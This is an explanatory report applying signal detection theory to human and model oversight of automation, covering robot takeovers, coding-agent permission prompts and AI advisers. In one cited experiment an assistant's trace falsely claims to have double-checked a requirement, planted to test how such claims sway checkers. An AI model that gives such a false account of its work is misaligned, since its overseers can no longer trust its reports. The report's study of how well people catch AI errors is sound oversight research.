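# Signal detection theory applied to human decisions to override automation

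## Overriding automation as a detection decision

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how an observer decides, from uncertain evidence, which of two states of the world holds. Psychologists developed it in the 1950s to study the perception of faint signals, and researchers have since applied it to medical diagnosis, factory inspection and jury verdicts. It also applies to a person who supervises an automated system and has to judge whether it is failing and whether to take over. The supervisor's sensitivity is how well they can tell failure from normal operation, and their criterion is how much evidence of failure they want before acting. A supervisor who rarely takes over may be unable to see failures, or may see them well enough but be reluctant to act. Better displays might help with the first problem but will do little for the second.

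### One supervisor, four outcomes

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots that learn from pooled experience, includes a simple supervisory job. A human operator watches a robot work under its current policy, the learned rule that selects its movements. The operator takes over when the robot needs correcting and can then return control to it. If the robot's arm stops just above a part it should pick up, the operator must judge from appearance alone whether the robot has lost the part and will go on hovering, or is lining up its grip and needs another two seconds.

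From here on, a failure means automation behaviour that, by some stated standard, calls for a takeover. A takeover is any act by which the operator stops or replaces what the automation is doing, including pressing a stop button. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the automation has failed and whether the operator takes over.

| | Operator takes over | Operator holds back |
|---|---|---|
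| Robot is failing | Justified takeover (a "hit") | Missed failure |
| Robot is sound | Needless takeover | Correct restraint |

The hit rate, H, is the share of failures at which the supervisor takes over. The needless-takeover rate, F, is the share of sound cases at which the supervisor takes over. The shares in the right-hand column are 1 − H and 1 − F, so H and F together fully describe performance, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out for yes/no tasks in general in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Readers can easily mistake F for the share of takeovers that were needless, which is usually much larger when failures are rare.

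Supervising software has the same structure. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment with a coding agent that asks its user for permission before running a command. The AI company hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced an ordinary command with a clearly dangerous one. Rejecting that command counts as a takeover, and 143 testers rejected it, a hit rate of 13.6%.

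### Evidence, sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that the operator combines everything they notice into a single quantity, the evidence variable x, which is larger the more the case looks like a failure. Only the operator can observe x, which is like how loud a tone sounds to a listener or how guilty a defendant seems to a juror. When the operator is supervising a robot, slow progress seems to increase x. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated robot during training, and the robot had been making less progress just before they took over than at other times.

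Sound robots sometimes stall too, though, and some failing robots move briskly. This variation, along with lapses of attention and noise in the operator's nervous system, makes x differ from case to case even when the true state is the same. The standard model therefore gives x two normal distributions with equal spread, one for sound cases and one for failing ones. The scale is arbitrary, so we can set the average of the sound cases to 0 and use their standard deviation as the unit. The average of the failing cases is then d' (pronounced "d prime"). This is the sensitivity, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. When d' = 0, the distributions coincide and the operator cannot tell failure from sound operation.

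The operator takes over when x exceeds some level k, the criterion. F is the part of the sound distribution that lies above k, and H is the part of the failing distribution that lies above k. If Φ(z) stands for the share of a standard normal distribution below z, then

H = Φ(d' − k)

F = Φ(−k)

This report's running example is a supervisor with d' = 2 and k = 1 who watches automation that fails in 5% of decisions. The formulas give H = Φ(1) and F = Φ(−1), so the supervisor catches about 84% of failures and interrupts about 16% of sound decisions.

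Researchers also use two other measures of where the criterion stands. The first is its distance from the midpoint between the two averages:

c = k − d'/2

Positive c means a strict supervisor, who takes over seldom; negative c means a lenient one, who takes over readily. The other measure, beta, is a likelihood ratio: the height of the failing distribution at k divided by the height of the sound distribution there. For equal-variance normal distributions the ratio simplifies to

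beta = exp(d' × c)

In the running example k sits at the midpoint, so c = 0 and beta = 1. Evidence at that level is as likely from a sound robot as from a failing one. A supervisor with beta = 3 would override only if the evidence were at least three times as likely from a failing robot as from a sound one. Stanislaw and Todorov note that many authors now prefer c, partly because beta changes with d' even when c stays the same. At c = 0.5, beta is about 1.6 for a supervisor with d' = 1 and about 2.7 for one with d' = 2. Beta is still useful because the costs of the two errors and the failure rate directly determine its best value.

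Now hold d' at 2 and let only k move.

| k | H | F | c | beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | −1.0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | −0.5 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 0.5 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 1.0 | 7.39 |

Plotting H against F for every possible k produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), a curve containing all the pairs of H and F that one sensitivity allows. A supervisor can move along it by becoming stricter, which means fewer needless takeovers but more missed failures, or more lenient, which does the reverse. Getting above the curve requires a larger d', meaning less overlap between the two distributions, which could come from a better view of the robot or more knowledge of how it goes wrong. The area under the curve summarizes sensitivity independently of k. For d' = 2 it is 0.92, which means that a supervisor shown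 a failing robot and a sound one side by side would pick out the failing one 92% of the time.

### Why counts and accuracy mislead

A second supervisor has the same sensitivity as the first, d' = 2, but a stricter criterion, k = 2. A third has the same criterion as the second but half the sensitivity, d' = 1. Each makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 concern failures.

| Supervisor | d' | k | Failures caught (of 50) | Needless takeovers (of 950) | All takeovers | Correct decisions |
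|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 42 | 151 | 193 | 84.1% |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 25 | 22 | 47 | 95.3% |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 8 | 22 | 30 | 93.6% |

The first and second supervisors are equally good at telling failures from normal operation, but the first takes over four times as often. A manager who scored accuracy would rank the second well above the first, although the second misses half of all failures. The third supervisor, who catches only 8 failures in 50, also beats the first on accuracy. Failures are so rare that supervisors can score well mostly by leaving the robot alone, and someone who never touched the controls would score 95.0%.

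Percent correct can also make two people with the same sensitivity appear to differ in ability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a memory test in which half the items are old and half are new. One participant has a hit rate of .84 and a false-alarm rate of .16, and gets 84% right. Another has a hit rate of .98 and a false-alarm rate of .50, and gets 74% right. Both have d' = 2, and they differ only in how readily they answer "old".

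Field data on takeovers have the same problem. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the coding agent work for longer without approval but also interrupted it more often. They may have become better at spotting trouble, lowered their criterion for interrupting, or given the agent harder tasks at which it fails more. The frequency of interruption is not enough to distinguish these explanations. A drop in interventions is also ambiguous. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning and deployment, warns that it need not mean improvement if failures are increasing.

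A hit rate alone has the same weakness, even when it comes from a careful experiment. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If they would also have rejected 13.6% of harmless commands, their d' was zero and they did no better than chance. If they would have rejected only 1% of harmless commands, their d' was about 1.2, and a strict criterion explains much of the poor result. Anthropic does not report how often these testers rejected harmless commands. It reports that Claude Code users in general reject 3% of permission prompts, but those are different people judging different commands, and some of their rejections may have been justified. The testers let most dangerous commands through, but the experiment does not show whether they failed to recognise the danger or had stopped looking for reasons to object.

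### Estimating both quantities from counts

Given H and F, the model runs backwards. Let z be the inverse of Φ, so that z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) about −1. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

and k = −z(F). An observer who recorded 42 takeovers at 50 failures and 151 takeovers at 950 sound cases would compute H = .840 and F = .159, and from them d' = 1.99 and c = 0.00, which recovers the first supervisor. The calculation takes one line in a spreadsheet. The hard part is knowing which cases were failures, above all among those where the supervisor held back.

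The formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Records of supervision are prone to this. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, treat the checking of AI-assisted work as a detection task and point out that a checking exercise contains few errors, so candidates often catch all of them or none. They use the log-linear correction, which adds one half to each count:

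H = (failures caught + 0.5) / (failures + 1)

F = (needless takeovers + 0.5) / (sound cases + 1)

Stanislaw and Todorov report that advocates of the log-linear correction apply it to all records, not only those with rates of 0 or 1. A common alternative changes only these extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases used to calculate the rate. This alternative biases the estimate of sensitivity, and the log-linear correction may well be more satisfactory.

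Neither correction can supply information that a short record lacks. Suppose a supervisor makes 100 decisions, catches all 5 failures and takes over needlessly in 15 of the 95 sound cases. The corrected estimate is d' = 2.4. If the supervisor performs at the same rates over 400 decisions, catching all 20 failures and taking over needlessly in 60 of the 380 sound cases, the estimate rises to 3.0 even though the supervisor has not improved. With only five failures, the correction limits how high anyone's estimate can be. This is one reason to pool several sessions before estimating d', provided the supervisor's sensitivity and criterion stayed much the same across them.

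A hit rate near its ceiling makes published results harder to interpret. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit recommendations from another AI assistant, some correct and some containing a planted error. They varied the trace, a written account of the checks the assistant claimed to have made. Across the five models, the hit rate was 99.3% with no trace and 100% with the most detailed one. In the most susceptible model, the rate of wrongly rejecting correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift of criterion, with the model becoming more suspicious. The model clearly rejected more readily, but it is harder to tell from d' whether it also became worse at discriminating, because when H is at its ceiling, any rise in F lowers the estimates of both d' and c. Better evidence for their interpretation is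 that 98% of the rejections of faulty recommendations named the requirement that had actually been violated.

### When the two distributions have different spreads

For d' to be independent of the criterion, both distributions must be normal and have the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal standard deviations the more doubtful of the two. It might fail for supervisors because sound operation tends to look much the same from one case to the next, while failures range from a dropped part to a grip that is a few millimetres off.

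Suppose failing cases still average 2 on the evidence scale but have a standard deviation of 1.5. A supervisor with k = 0 then has H of about 91% and F of 50%, and the usual formula gives d' = 1.33. At k = 1 it gives 1.67, and at k = 2 it gives 2.00. The supervisor has become stricter but no better at telling failing cases from others, so it would be wrong to read the rise in d' as a gain in skill.

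Researchers cannot detect the problem from a single pair of H and F, because any pair fits some equal-variance model. They need several points on the same ROC curve, which they usually get by asking for graded judgements, for example from "certainly sound" to "certainly failing", and treating each boundary between grades as a separate criterion. When z(H) is plotted against z(F), the points fall on a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the sound cases divided by that of the failing ones. The slope is 1 when the spreads are equal and 0.67 in the example above. When it is clearly different from 1, the area under the ROC curve is a safer measure of sensitivity than d'.

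Graded judgements help only if they follow the evidence, and supervisors' confidence sometimes does not. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that passed all the visible checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher in the tasks where they did. Confidence in a finished program is not the same as a graded judgement of whether the agent has erred, but these results suggest that a log of self-reported confidence may be a poor substitute for properly collected ratings.

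### From psychophysics to the oversight of AI

Signal detection theory builds on Gustav Fechner's 1860 proposal that a sensation is a noisy measurement. The same weight can feel slightly heavier on one lift than on the next, so errors in comparing two weights indicate how distinct they feel. In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied similar reasoning to tasks in which an observer judges one stimulus at a time and needs a criterion for answering yes or no. David Green and Swets set out the mature theory in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, which became the standard reference.

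Signal detection theory was appealing because it explained disagreements that had looked like differences in competence. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently, which disturbed the profession in the 1940s. Part of the reason was that the radiologists used different criteria. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images once with a lenient criterion and re-examine the positive ones with a strict criterion.

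Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to people who monitor machines. Their examples were automated factories, airliner flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automatic alarm monitors the process and a human operator decides what to do when it sounds. They modelled the operator and alarm as one detection system with two noisy, partly overlapping sources of evidence, and showed that the system's performance depends heavily on how the alarm's setting and the operator's strategy interact.

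Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) make the fullest proposal for AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Laws and ethical guidelines in many countries require effective human oversight of AI in high-risk uses, and Langer and colleagues argue that such oversight depends on people reliably detecting the system's errors. They recommend analysing that ability as sensitivity and response bias (the usual psychological name for where the criterion lies). They extend the analysis from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, which requires choosing a standard of fairness before counting hits and misses. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that used detection theory to study how the design of displayed information affects people who check what an AI system has extracted from documents. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same two measures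 to language models themselves, to describe when they act and when they hold back.

### Takeovers as training data

For most of this history, a takeover mattered for its immediate effect, such as saving the part or wasting a minute. Now developers also train robots on records of takeovers. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes this as an established practice with several approaches. One family of methods adds the operator's actions during a takeover to the training set, so that the robot learns to imitate them. Another uses takeovers in reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error from a signal of success.

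Some of these methods also learn from the operator's decisions not to intervene. The robot-learning system Sirius, as *UniIntervene++* (2026) summarises it, treats takeovers both as corrective labels and as evidence of how far the human trusts the robot. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) treats the decision to intervene or not as a direct signal of which behaviour is unacceptable, and its experiments reduce that decision to whether to use an emergency stop. All four outcomes can therefore end up in the data without labels to distinguish them. *Learning from Fleet Experience* applies a filter to reduce the influence of hesitant or abrupt movements around the moment of takeover, but this does not identify which takeovers were necessary. In the running example, 151 of the 193 takeovers would enter the training set as corrections even though the robot was doing nothing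 wrong, and 8 failures would be treated as behaviour the supervisor found acceptable.

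## What counts as a failure, and how well a supervisor can see it

The counts in the running example assume that someone knows which 50 of the 1,000 decisions were failures. In a hearing test, the experimenter knows the right answer because they control whether the tone plays. With takeovers, someone has to choose a standard for failure before the decisions can be scored, and the same takeover can be a hit under one standard and a false alarm under another.

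### Four standards for failure

Suppose a driver is supervising an automated car on a country road. The car passes a parked lorry at 60 km/h with 40 cm to spare, and the driver grabs the wheel in alarm. Without the takeover, the car would have got through untouched. It could also have slowed to 40 km/h first, which would have taken about a second longer and left much more room for error. The company that runs the car requires a gap of at least 30 cm.

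| Standard | The automation fails when | This takeover is |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | harm would have followed without a takeover | needless |
| Best action | a clearly better action was available | justified |
| Rule | its action broke a stated rule | needless |
| Preference | the supervisor disliked its behaviour | justified |

The outcome standard is probably closest to what most people want from supervision, but once the driver has steered away, nobody sees what the car would have done. Simulators avoid this problem. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, an experiment on drivers' steering, classifies each failure by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. Outcomes also depend on luck, since a manoeuvre that causes a collision one time in twenty will look sound the other nineteen times.

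Comparing an action with the best available one removes the effect of luck, but someone has to rank the alternatives. Almost any action is slightly worse than the best, so the analyst must also decide how much worse counts as a failure, and that margin largely determines the failure rate.

Rules are easier to apply to a log. Peh and colleagues use a rule-based standard for people who check AI-assisted work. Refusing or cancelling something that breaks no written rule counts as a false alarm, and the checker should instead raise the matter with whoever owns the decision. But rules can be a poor guide to when a skilled person should act. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) gives an example from air traffic control, where two aircraft are in conflict when they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A controller with many climbing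 and descending aircraft may act urgently on a pair 8 miles apart, because the two could close while the controller is busy elsewhere. Under the rule, this intervention is needless, even though it may be very good work.

The preference standard suits some purposes, such as checking that a car does not frighten its passengers. It becomes circular if the analyst treats the takeover itself as proof that the supervisor disliked what the automation was doing. Every takeover is then a hit and every case of restraint is correct, so H is 100%, F is zero and there is nothing left to measure. Training methods that treat each takeover as a sign of unacceptable behaviour make this assumption. An analyst can avoid this by collecting the preference separately, for instance by having the supervisor judge recordings afterwards.

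Definitions of oversight often mix standards. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) want overseers to intervene when "professional judgment, established criteria, or legal provisions" call for it, but judge the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces harm. An overseer could intervene correctly by the first standard without reducing harm.

The choice of what counts as a failure also affects the numbers. Suppose the 50 failures in the running example are decisions that would have led to harm. Another 60 decisions were safe but alarming, and the supervisor took over in 50 of them. When the supervisor reviews the recordings, they dislike all 110 decisions.

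| | Outcome standard | Preference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 5% | 11% |
| Hit rate | 84% (42 of 50) | 84% (92 of 110) |
| Needless-takeover rate | 16% (151 of 950) | 11% (101 of 890) |
| Share of takeovers at failures | 22% | 48% |
| d' | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| c | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Both columns describe the same supervisor and the same log. Two studies that use different standards can therefore reach different conclusions about how good supervisors are, even if the supervisors did the same things.

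### Grading failures instead of sorting them

All four standards sort cases into two boxes, and a case near the boundary fits neither box well. Parasuraman and colleagues propose grading the cases instead. In their fuzzy signal detection theory, s is the degree to which a case is a failure, from 0 to 1, and r is the strength of the response on the same scale. In the air traffic example they set s at 1 for a collision, 0.9 for a separation of 5 miles, 0.5 for 10 miles and practically 0 for 20. Each case then belongs partly to several outcomes:

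Hit = min(s, r)

Missed failure = max(s − r, 0)

Needless takeover = max(r − s, 0)

Correct restraint = min(1 − s, 1 − r)

The four values add up to 1. H is the sum of the hits divided by the sum of s, and F is the sum of the needless takeovers divided by the sum of 1 − s. The usual formulas then give d' and the criterion.

A takeover usually either happens or does not, so r is 1 or 0. With r = 1 the case counts as a hit to degree s and a needless takeover to degree 1 − s. With r = 0 it is a missed failure to degree s and correct restraint to degree 1 − s. Here are five decisions:

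| s | Takeover? | Hit | Needless takeover | Missed failure | Correct restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | yes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | no | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

H is 1.5/2.0, or 75%, and F is 0.5/3.0, or 17%, which gives d' = 1.64.

This method is useful because it keeps information that a yes/no standard discards. A takeover just before a likely collision counts mostly as a hit, while one in plainly safe conditions counts as an error. Grading also suits failures that develop gradually, such as a slow rise in a power plant's core temperature, because the signal value s can rise as the failure develops.

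The score in this example is well short of perfect, even though the supervisor took over in exactly the two cases most like failures and nobody limited to yes or no could have done better. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that forced yes/no responses can make accuracy look too low, and that the penalty grows as s approaches 0.5. A supervisor who happens to draw more of these middling cases will look worse than a colleague who does not. The grades are also partly subjective. An analyst has to distinguish the degree of failure from doubt about whether a failure occurred, because a mild failure and a case that nobody managed to classify might both get 0.5.

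As an alternative for yes/no responses, Parasuraman and colleagues suggest running the ordinary analysis with a cutoff on s, then repeating it with a different cutoff. This seems the better first choice for takeover records because it keeps the usual meaning of d' and shows how much a conclusion depends on where the cutoff for failure is set. Fuzzy scoring is more useful when supervisors can also give graded responses, such as slowing a robot or stating how sure they are that it has failed.

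### What limits sensitivity

Even when the standard for what counts as a failure is fixed, d' describes a person in a particular situation, so changing the display or the task can change it. Langer and colleagues therefore look for influences on error detection in the task, the system and the person.

The first limit is what the supervisor can observe. If a failing robot and a sound one look identical on the screen, d' is zero, however attentive the operator. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can "independently see into the loop". Independence matters for a mathematical reason. If two sources of evidence have independent noise and the supervisor weighs them well, their sensitivities combine as

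d' = √(d'₁² + d'₂²)

A camera view with a sensitivity of 1.5 and a grip-force reading with a sensitivity of 1.3 give a combined sensitivity of about 2.0, the value in the running example. A second source that only repeats the first adds nothing. An AI agent's summary of its own work can have this problem, since whatever misled the agent during the work may also have misled it about the result.

Time also limits how well a supervisor can see a failure. A longer look usually gives more evidence, but a supervisor may have only seconds, and sensitivity can decline over a long watch. Knowledge of the task matters too. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets on people who received advice from an AI. In one dataset, people working alone were 88% accurate at judging whether book reviews were positive or negative. In another, they were only 51% accurate,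 barely better than chance, at telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Someone supervising an AI on the hotel reviews would have almost no independent basis for overruling it.

### Telling sensitivity from criterion

A researcher needs H and F from both before and after a new display or training course to tell whether it changed sensitivity, the criterion, or both. A more lenient criterion raises both rates, while greater sensitivity with c unchanged raises H and lowers F. Sensitivity and the criterion often change together, so the direction of change in H and F can suggest what happened, but the researcher still has to calculate d' and c. Overall accuracy is not enough. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two interfaces for AI decision aids can produce equal performance while leading people to use different evidence thresholds and make different errors.

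Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested whether explanations help. They had 131 students choose uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions, with at most 25 seconds for each. An automated adviser recommended Plan A and was wrong 25% of the time. Choosing Plan B amounts to a takeover. A basic display showed how the adviser weighted speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. A fuller display also showed the scores it calculated and the conditions it took into account. Each student used the fuller display for half the missions. About half the students also saw whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

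Tatasciore and colleagues count accepting correct advice as a hit. The table restates their results in terms of takeovers, which reverses the sign of c but does not change d'.

| Condition | Wrong advice rejected (H) | Correct advice rejected (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 72% | 14% | 1.81 | 0.25 |
| Fuller display | 73% | 9% | 2.15 | 0.39 |
| Adviser somewhat confident | 74% | 13% | 1.87 | 0.23 |
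| Adviser highly confident | 64% | 9% | 1.80 | 0.53 |

The fuller display increased sensitivity, but the students caught hardly any more of the adviser's errors because they also became more reluctant to overrule it. In the equal-variance model, the rise in d' would have lifted the hit rate from about 74% to 80% if the criterion c had stayed at 0.25. With the stricter criterion, the model gives 75%. The explanation helped almost entirely by reducing needless takeovers.

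When the adviser stated high confidence, students rejected both correct and incorrect advice less often, and d' did not change significantly. The effect was therefore almost entirely a shift in criterion. That shift was reasonable up to a point, since highly confident advice was wrong 10% of the time and somewhat confident advice 40%.

Later results make the benefit of explanations look less dependable. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two more experiments, with 73 and 88 people, that found no significant overall effect of the fuller display on sensitivity (d'). When the results were pooled with four earlier experiments on the same kind of task, sensitivity did improve, again because people accepted more correct advice and not because they caught more errors. Practice may matter, since in the second experiment the fuller display made no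 difference to sensitivity in the first block of 50 missions but increased it in the last. When people could choose whether to open the fuller display, they did so on only 41% of missions.

Other tasks have given better results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, includes work in which more transparent automation led people to both accept more correct proposals and reject more wrong ones. So explanations can help people catch errors, but a rise in d' alone does not show that people caught more of them.

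Berger and colleagues studied a larger sample of over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. If refusing to switch counts as an override, H = 80% and F = 66%, so d' is only about 0.4 and c is about −0.6. This means that people overrode the AI readily but were poor at telling its wrong answers from its right ones. This d' is not comparable with the students' 1.8 because it covers only cases in which the person already disagreed with the AI. Across 16 further conditions in which the AI explained its answers, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall gain in discrimination.

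They recommend instead that the person and the AI judge separately, and that a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settle any disagreement. This was more accurate in all ten datasets. The second person sided against the AI in 47% of the cases where it was wrong and 29% of those where it was right, which gives a d' of about 0.5, hardly better than before. These are averages over very different tasks, but they suggest that the procedure worked mainly by overriding the AI less often, which improved accuracy because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

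### Failures that give no outward sign

Automation can also get worse without any single decision looking unusual. An inspection system's accuracy may fall from 90% to 85% while each new error looks like the old ones. The supervisor then has to notice that errors have become more frequent.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how well 60 people could tell when an automated system that looked for scratches on smartphone screens became less reliable. In each of 12 scenarios, participants first learned how reliable the system was, either 75% or 90%. They then watched 100 more trials, in which its reliability stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points, and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought it had dropped. Tan and colleagues define the detection threshold as the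 drop that a participant has a 50% chance of reporting by a given trial. After 100 trials, the threshold was 2.5 points for the system that began at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that began at 90%. After only 20 trials, it was 18 and 16 points, though these are extrapolations, since no drop exceeded 10 points.

The fitted curves imply that a reliable system does not dull people's ability to notice decline. They also give the probability of a report when nothing had changed. Using that probability as F, one can calculate d' and c for a typical participant facing a 5-point loss.

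| Initial reliability | Reports after a 5-point loss (H) | Reports with no loss (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 68% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 90% | 55% | 9% | 1.5 | 0.6 |

People who began with the better system were more sensitive to the loss but used a much stricter criterion for reporting it, which accounts for their higher threshold. Tan and colleagues also suggest that high early reliability makes people more conservative. The difference in sensitivity makes statistical sense because five extra errors in 100 trials are easier to distinguish from chance when reliability starts at 90% than at 75%. If errors occur at random, their number typically varies by about 3 at 90% reliability and by more than 4 at 75%.

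The threshold fell over time both because participants gathered more evidence and because they had more opportunities to press the button by mistake. For the system that began at 75%, d' for a 5-point loss rose from about 0.5 after 20 trials to 1.0 after 100. Over the same period, the chance of a report when there was no loss rose from 2% to 31%.

### When the evidence comes with an account of the work

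Supervisors of AI systems increasingly see a trace, a written account of what the system did, along with its output. The experiment by Chen and colleagues isolates the effect of the trace, though its subjects were language models, not people. In each of its 19 tasks, a recommended restaurant had to meet all of a customer's requirements, and if it didn't, one of the customer reviews on display revealed the error. The traces ranged from no trace to eight steps, one of which was a claim to have double-checked a particular requirement, and this claim was false when the recommendation was wrong.

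| Trace | Correct recommendations rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed walkthrough | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Walkthrough plus the double-check claim | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

These results pool the five models on reviews that did not name the restaurant they described. The criterion moved a long way towards rejection, while d' changed little. But a few more misses would have changed d' noticeably, because the models caught nearly every error. They missed about 4 of 285 errors when they were given no trace, and none when they were given the detailed walkthrough. If they had also missed four with the walkthrough, d' would have been about 1.9 and c about −1.2. The criterion would still have shifted towards rejection, but part of the change would have looked like a loss of sensitivity.

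Chen and colleagues attribute the effect more to the trace's claims of verification than to its length, partly because the longest trace caused no more rejections than the next longest. This evidence is suggestive, but they did not test a long trace without such claims.

Adding the restaurant's name to each review reduced needless rejections in every model. With the longest trace, the rate in the most susceptible model fell from 96% to 65%. Chen and colleagues treat this as removing part of the criterion shift. It could equally be a gain in observability, since the names gave the models information they had lacked. About 60% of their stated reasons for rejecting correct recommendations had been that they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Even with the names, three of the models rejected more correct work as the traces became more elaborate, while the rejection rates of the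 other two, both made by Anthropic, barely changed.

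## How the costs of the two errors set the criterion

A checker that rejects 60% of correct recommendations may be far too suspicious or about right, depending on what each error costs. If accepting a wrong recommendation could send someone with a nut allergy to the wrong restaurant, many needless rejections may be justified. Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate the one criterion with the lowest expected cost, given the costs of the two errors, the failure rate and the checker's sensitivity.

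### Deriving the best criterion

M is the cost of a missed failure and N is the cost of a needless takeover, both in the same unit, such as minutes or money. We assume for now that the two correct outcomes cost nothing. P is the probability that the automation is failing, given the evidence x that the supervisor sees.

Taking over is a mistake only if the automation is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × N. Holding back is a mistake only if the automation is failing, so its expected cost is P × M. Taking over is therefore cheaper when

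P × M > (1 − P) × N

which is the same as

P / (1 − P) > N / M

The left side is the odds of failure after seeing the evidence. By Bayes' rule, it equals the odds before seeing the evidence, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of x. Moving the failure rate to the other side gives the rule: take over when the likelihood ratio exceeds

beta* = ((1 − p) / p) × (N / M)

The asterisk marks the best value. Since beta = exp(d' × c), the best distance from the midpoint is c* = ln(beta*) / d'. On the evidence scale, the best criterion is therefore

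k* = d'/2 + ln(beta*) / d'

Suppose a missed failure leads to 19 minutes of repairs and a needless takeover wastes one minute. At a failure rate of 5%, (1 − p)/p is 19 and N/M is 1/19, so beta* = 1 and, for d' = 2, k* = 1. The supervisor in the running example uses this criterion. No other criterion would lose less time on average, even though this one produces 151 needless takeovers in 1,000 decisions.

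The rule can also be stated without the evidence scale. The supervisor should take over when P, the probability that the robot is failing, exceeds N / (N + M), where N is the cost of a needless takeover and M is the cost of a missed failure. If N is 1 and M is 19, the threshold is 5%, so the supervisor should often interrupt a robot that is probably working properly.

In the next table, d' stays at 2 and the failure rate at 5%. Only the cost of a missed failure varies, expressed as a multiple of the cost of a needless takeover.

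| Cost of a missed failure | Take over when P exceeds | k* | H | F | Missed failures (of 50) | Needless takeovers (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.47 | 32% | 0.7% | 34 | 6 |
| 5 | 17% | 1.67 | 63% | 4.8% | 18 | 45 |
| 19 | 5% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 8 | 151 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.17 | 97% | 43% | 2 | 411 |

When the two errors have equal costs, the criterion that minimizes expected cost also maximizes percent correct, but a supervisor using it misses two thirds of failures. Percent correct is a fair score for a supervisor only when the costs are equal.

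Sensitivity also affects k*, because the formula divides ln(beta*) by d'. If the supervisor's d' is 1 instead of 2, k* is 3.44 when the costs are equal, and the supervisor should catch fewer than 1% of failures. At a cost ratio of 100 to 1, the same supervisor should override 88% of the automation's sound decisions. A supervisor who can barely detect failures does best to act mainly on the costs and the failure rate, and will therefore seem either inattentive or too quick to intervene.

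### When correct outcomes have costs too

Justified takeovers are rarely free. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the general formula, which uses the value V of all four outcomes:

beta* = ((1 − p) / p) × [V(correct restraint) − V(needless takeover)] / [V(justified takeover) − V(missed failure)]

The difference in the numerator is what the supervisor loses by interrupting automation that is working correctly, and the difference in the denominator is what they gain by catching a failure. Only these differences matter, so a bonus of 100 for each failure caught should have the same effect on the criterion as a fine of 100 for each failure missed.

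The effort of taking over appears in both differences, because the supervisor spends it whether or not the automation was failing. If each takeover takes effort e, and M and N cover all other costs, then

beta* = ((1 − p) / p) × (N + e) / (M − e)

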